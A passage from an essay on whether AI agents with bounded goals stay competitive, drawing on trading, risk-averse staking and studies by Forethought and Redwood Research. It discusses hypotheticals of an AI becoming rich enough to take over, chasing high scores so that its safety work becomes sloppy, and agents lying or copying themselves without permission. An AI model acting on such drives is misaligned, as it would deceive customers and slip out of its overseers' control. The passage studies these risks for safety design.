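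An AI that is competitive when it manages a firm's capital can fall far behind when it manages its own. In the earlier bet that wins 60% of the time, the AI stakes about $20 under the formula, whether it has $1,000 or $1 million. Starting with $1,000, it would have about $3,000 on average after 500 bets. A Kelly bettor, who stakes a fifth of its wealth each time, would typically have more than $23 million. Forethought counts this slow growth as an advantage, because it stops a badly behaved AI from becoming rich enough to take over.

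The payment scheme also works only when the firm can measure results. Profit is easy to measure, but the quality of AI safety research is not. Forethought suggests paying for such work later, once people can judge it, or auditing a sample in depth.

It is uncertain whether training can produce this kind of caution. Developers can realistically train an AI only on small gambles, but they need it to stay cautious when the stakes are enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, using several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small language model, choose cautiously at low stakes. According to Forethought, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes. This is encouraging, but a small model's choices are limited evidence of what a much more capable agent would do with a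 real opportunity.

Developers could also satisfy an AI's unintended desires when doing so takes few resources, as Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends. In the post's central case, an AI mostly wants to help but also wants high scores so badly that its safety work becomes sloppy. If its developers gave it the scores, it might concentrate on the work. Satisfying the desire could thus make the AI more useful, and so more competitive.

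*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that a single unlimited desire is enough to make someone insatiable. People want a limited amount of oxygen, for example, but may never feel that the world is good enough. An AI with a hundred desires therefore has a bounded aim only if every one of them is limited. This is easy to check for a trading program whose objective people have written down, but may be impossible at present for a trained neural network.

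### When bounded designs would lose share

A bounded design could lose market share without disappearing, as traders that pay out their profits do. It would be most likely to lose share under these conditions:

- The system decides for itself how much to invest, or its owner also stops investing at some point.
- Profits go back into the business, and returns stay high as it grows.
- The best competitor takes nearly everything, so a system that holds back slightly gets nothing.
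- Finished systems are slow to restart, or each new task needs a person's approval.
- Systems can copy themselves without permission.

Losing share is less dangerous for a bounded system if its owner can keep giving it new tasks and equipment.

A rule against lying puts a system at the greatest disadvantage when lies are profitable and hard to detect, whether or not the system's goal has a limit. Competition could therefore weaken the rules that constrain bounded systems while leaving their limited goals in place.

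### From trading programs to general AI agents

General AI agents, which can do many kinds of tasks for people and companies, will compete under different conditions. Exchanges reward being first by a few nanoseconds, but an agent that spends an hour writing software gains nothing from such a lead. Speed can still matter in unexpected places, as it did with the shopping agents that accepted the first proposal.

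A trading program's earnings can also go straight back into larger trades, whereas when an agent books a holiday or fixes code, the payment goes to the company that runs it and the job is over. Many of these tasks are bounded, so a customer may well prefer an agent that stops when it has finished. Ad auctions are a closer comparison than exchanges in this respect, because one company's software works for many clients and its survival depends on keeping them.

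Customers can also reject an agent that lies or overspends, but how well this works depends on what they notice. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker model got worse prices and hardly noticed.

Other differences make general agents more worrying. A trading program can do little except send, change and cancel orders, while a general agent may be able to persuade people, hire them, write software and perhaps copy itself. A rule such as "never deceive anyone" therefore rules out many more options for a general agent than for a trading program. Hendrycks's argument about weak constraints should be stronger for general agents, and the trading evidence may understate the competitive pressure against bounded designs.

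There may also be fewer competing designs. Millions of agents can run on a few models, so one developer's decision to train for bounded aims could change a large part of the market at once. With so few models, luck and a developer's other advantages could also decide which aims spread.

Simulated businesses, such as the vending-machine contests, are more like this kind of market than an exchange is, because the agents choose what to buy, whom to deal with and which agreements to keep. Researchers could run the experiment with profit targets there and let the agents spend money on better locations or faster deliveries. They would then see whether bounded agents invest less, and whether they lose customers as a result.
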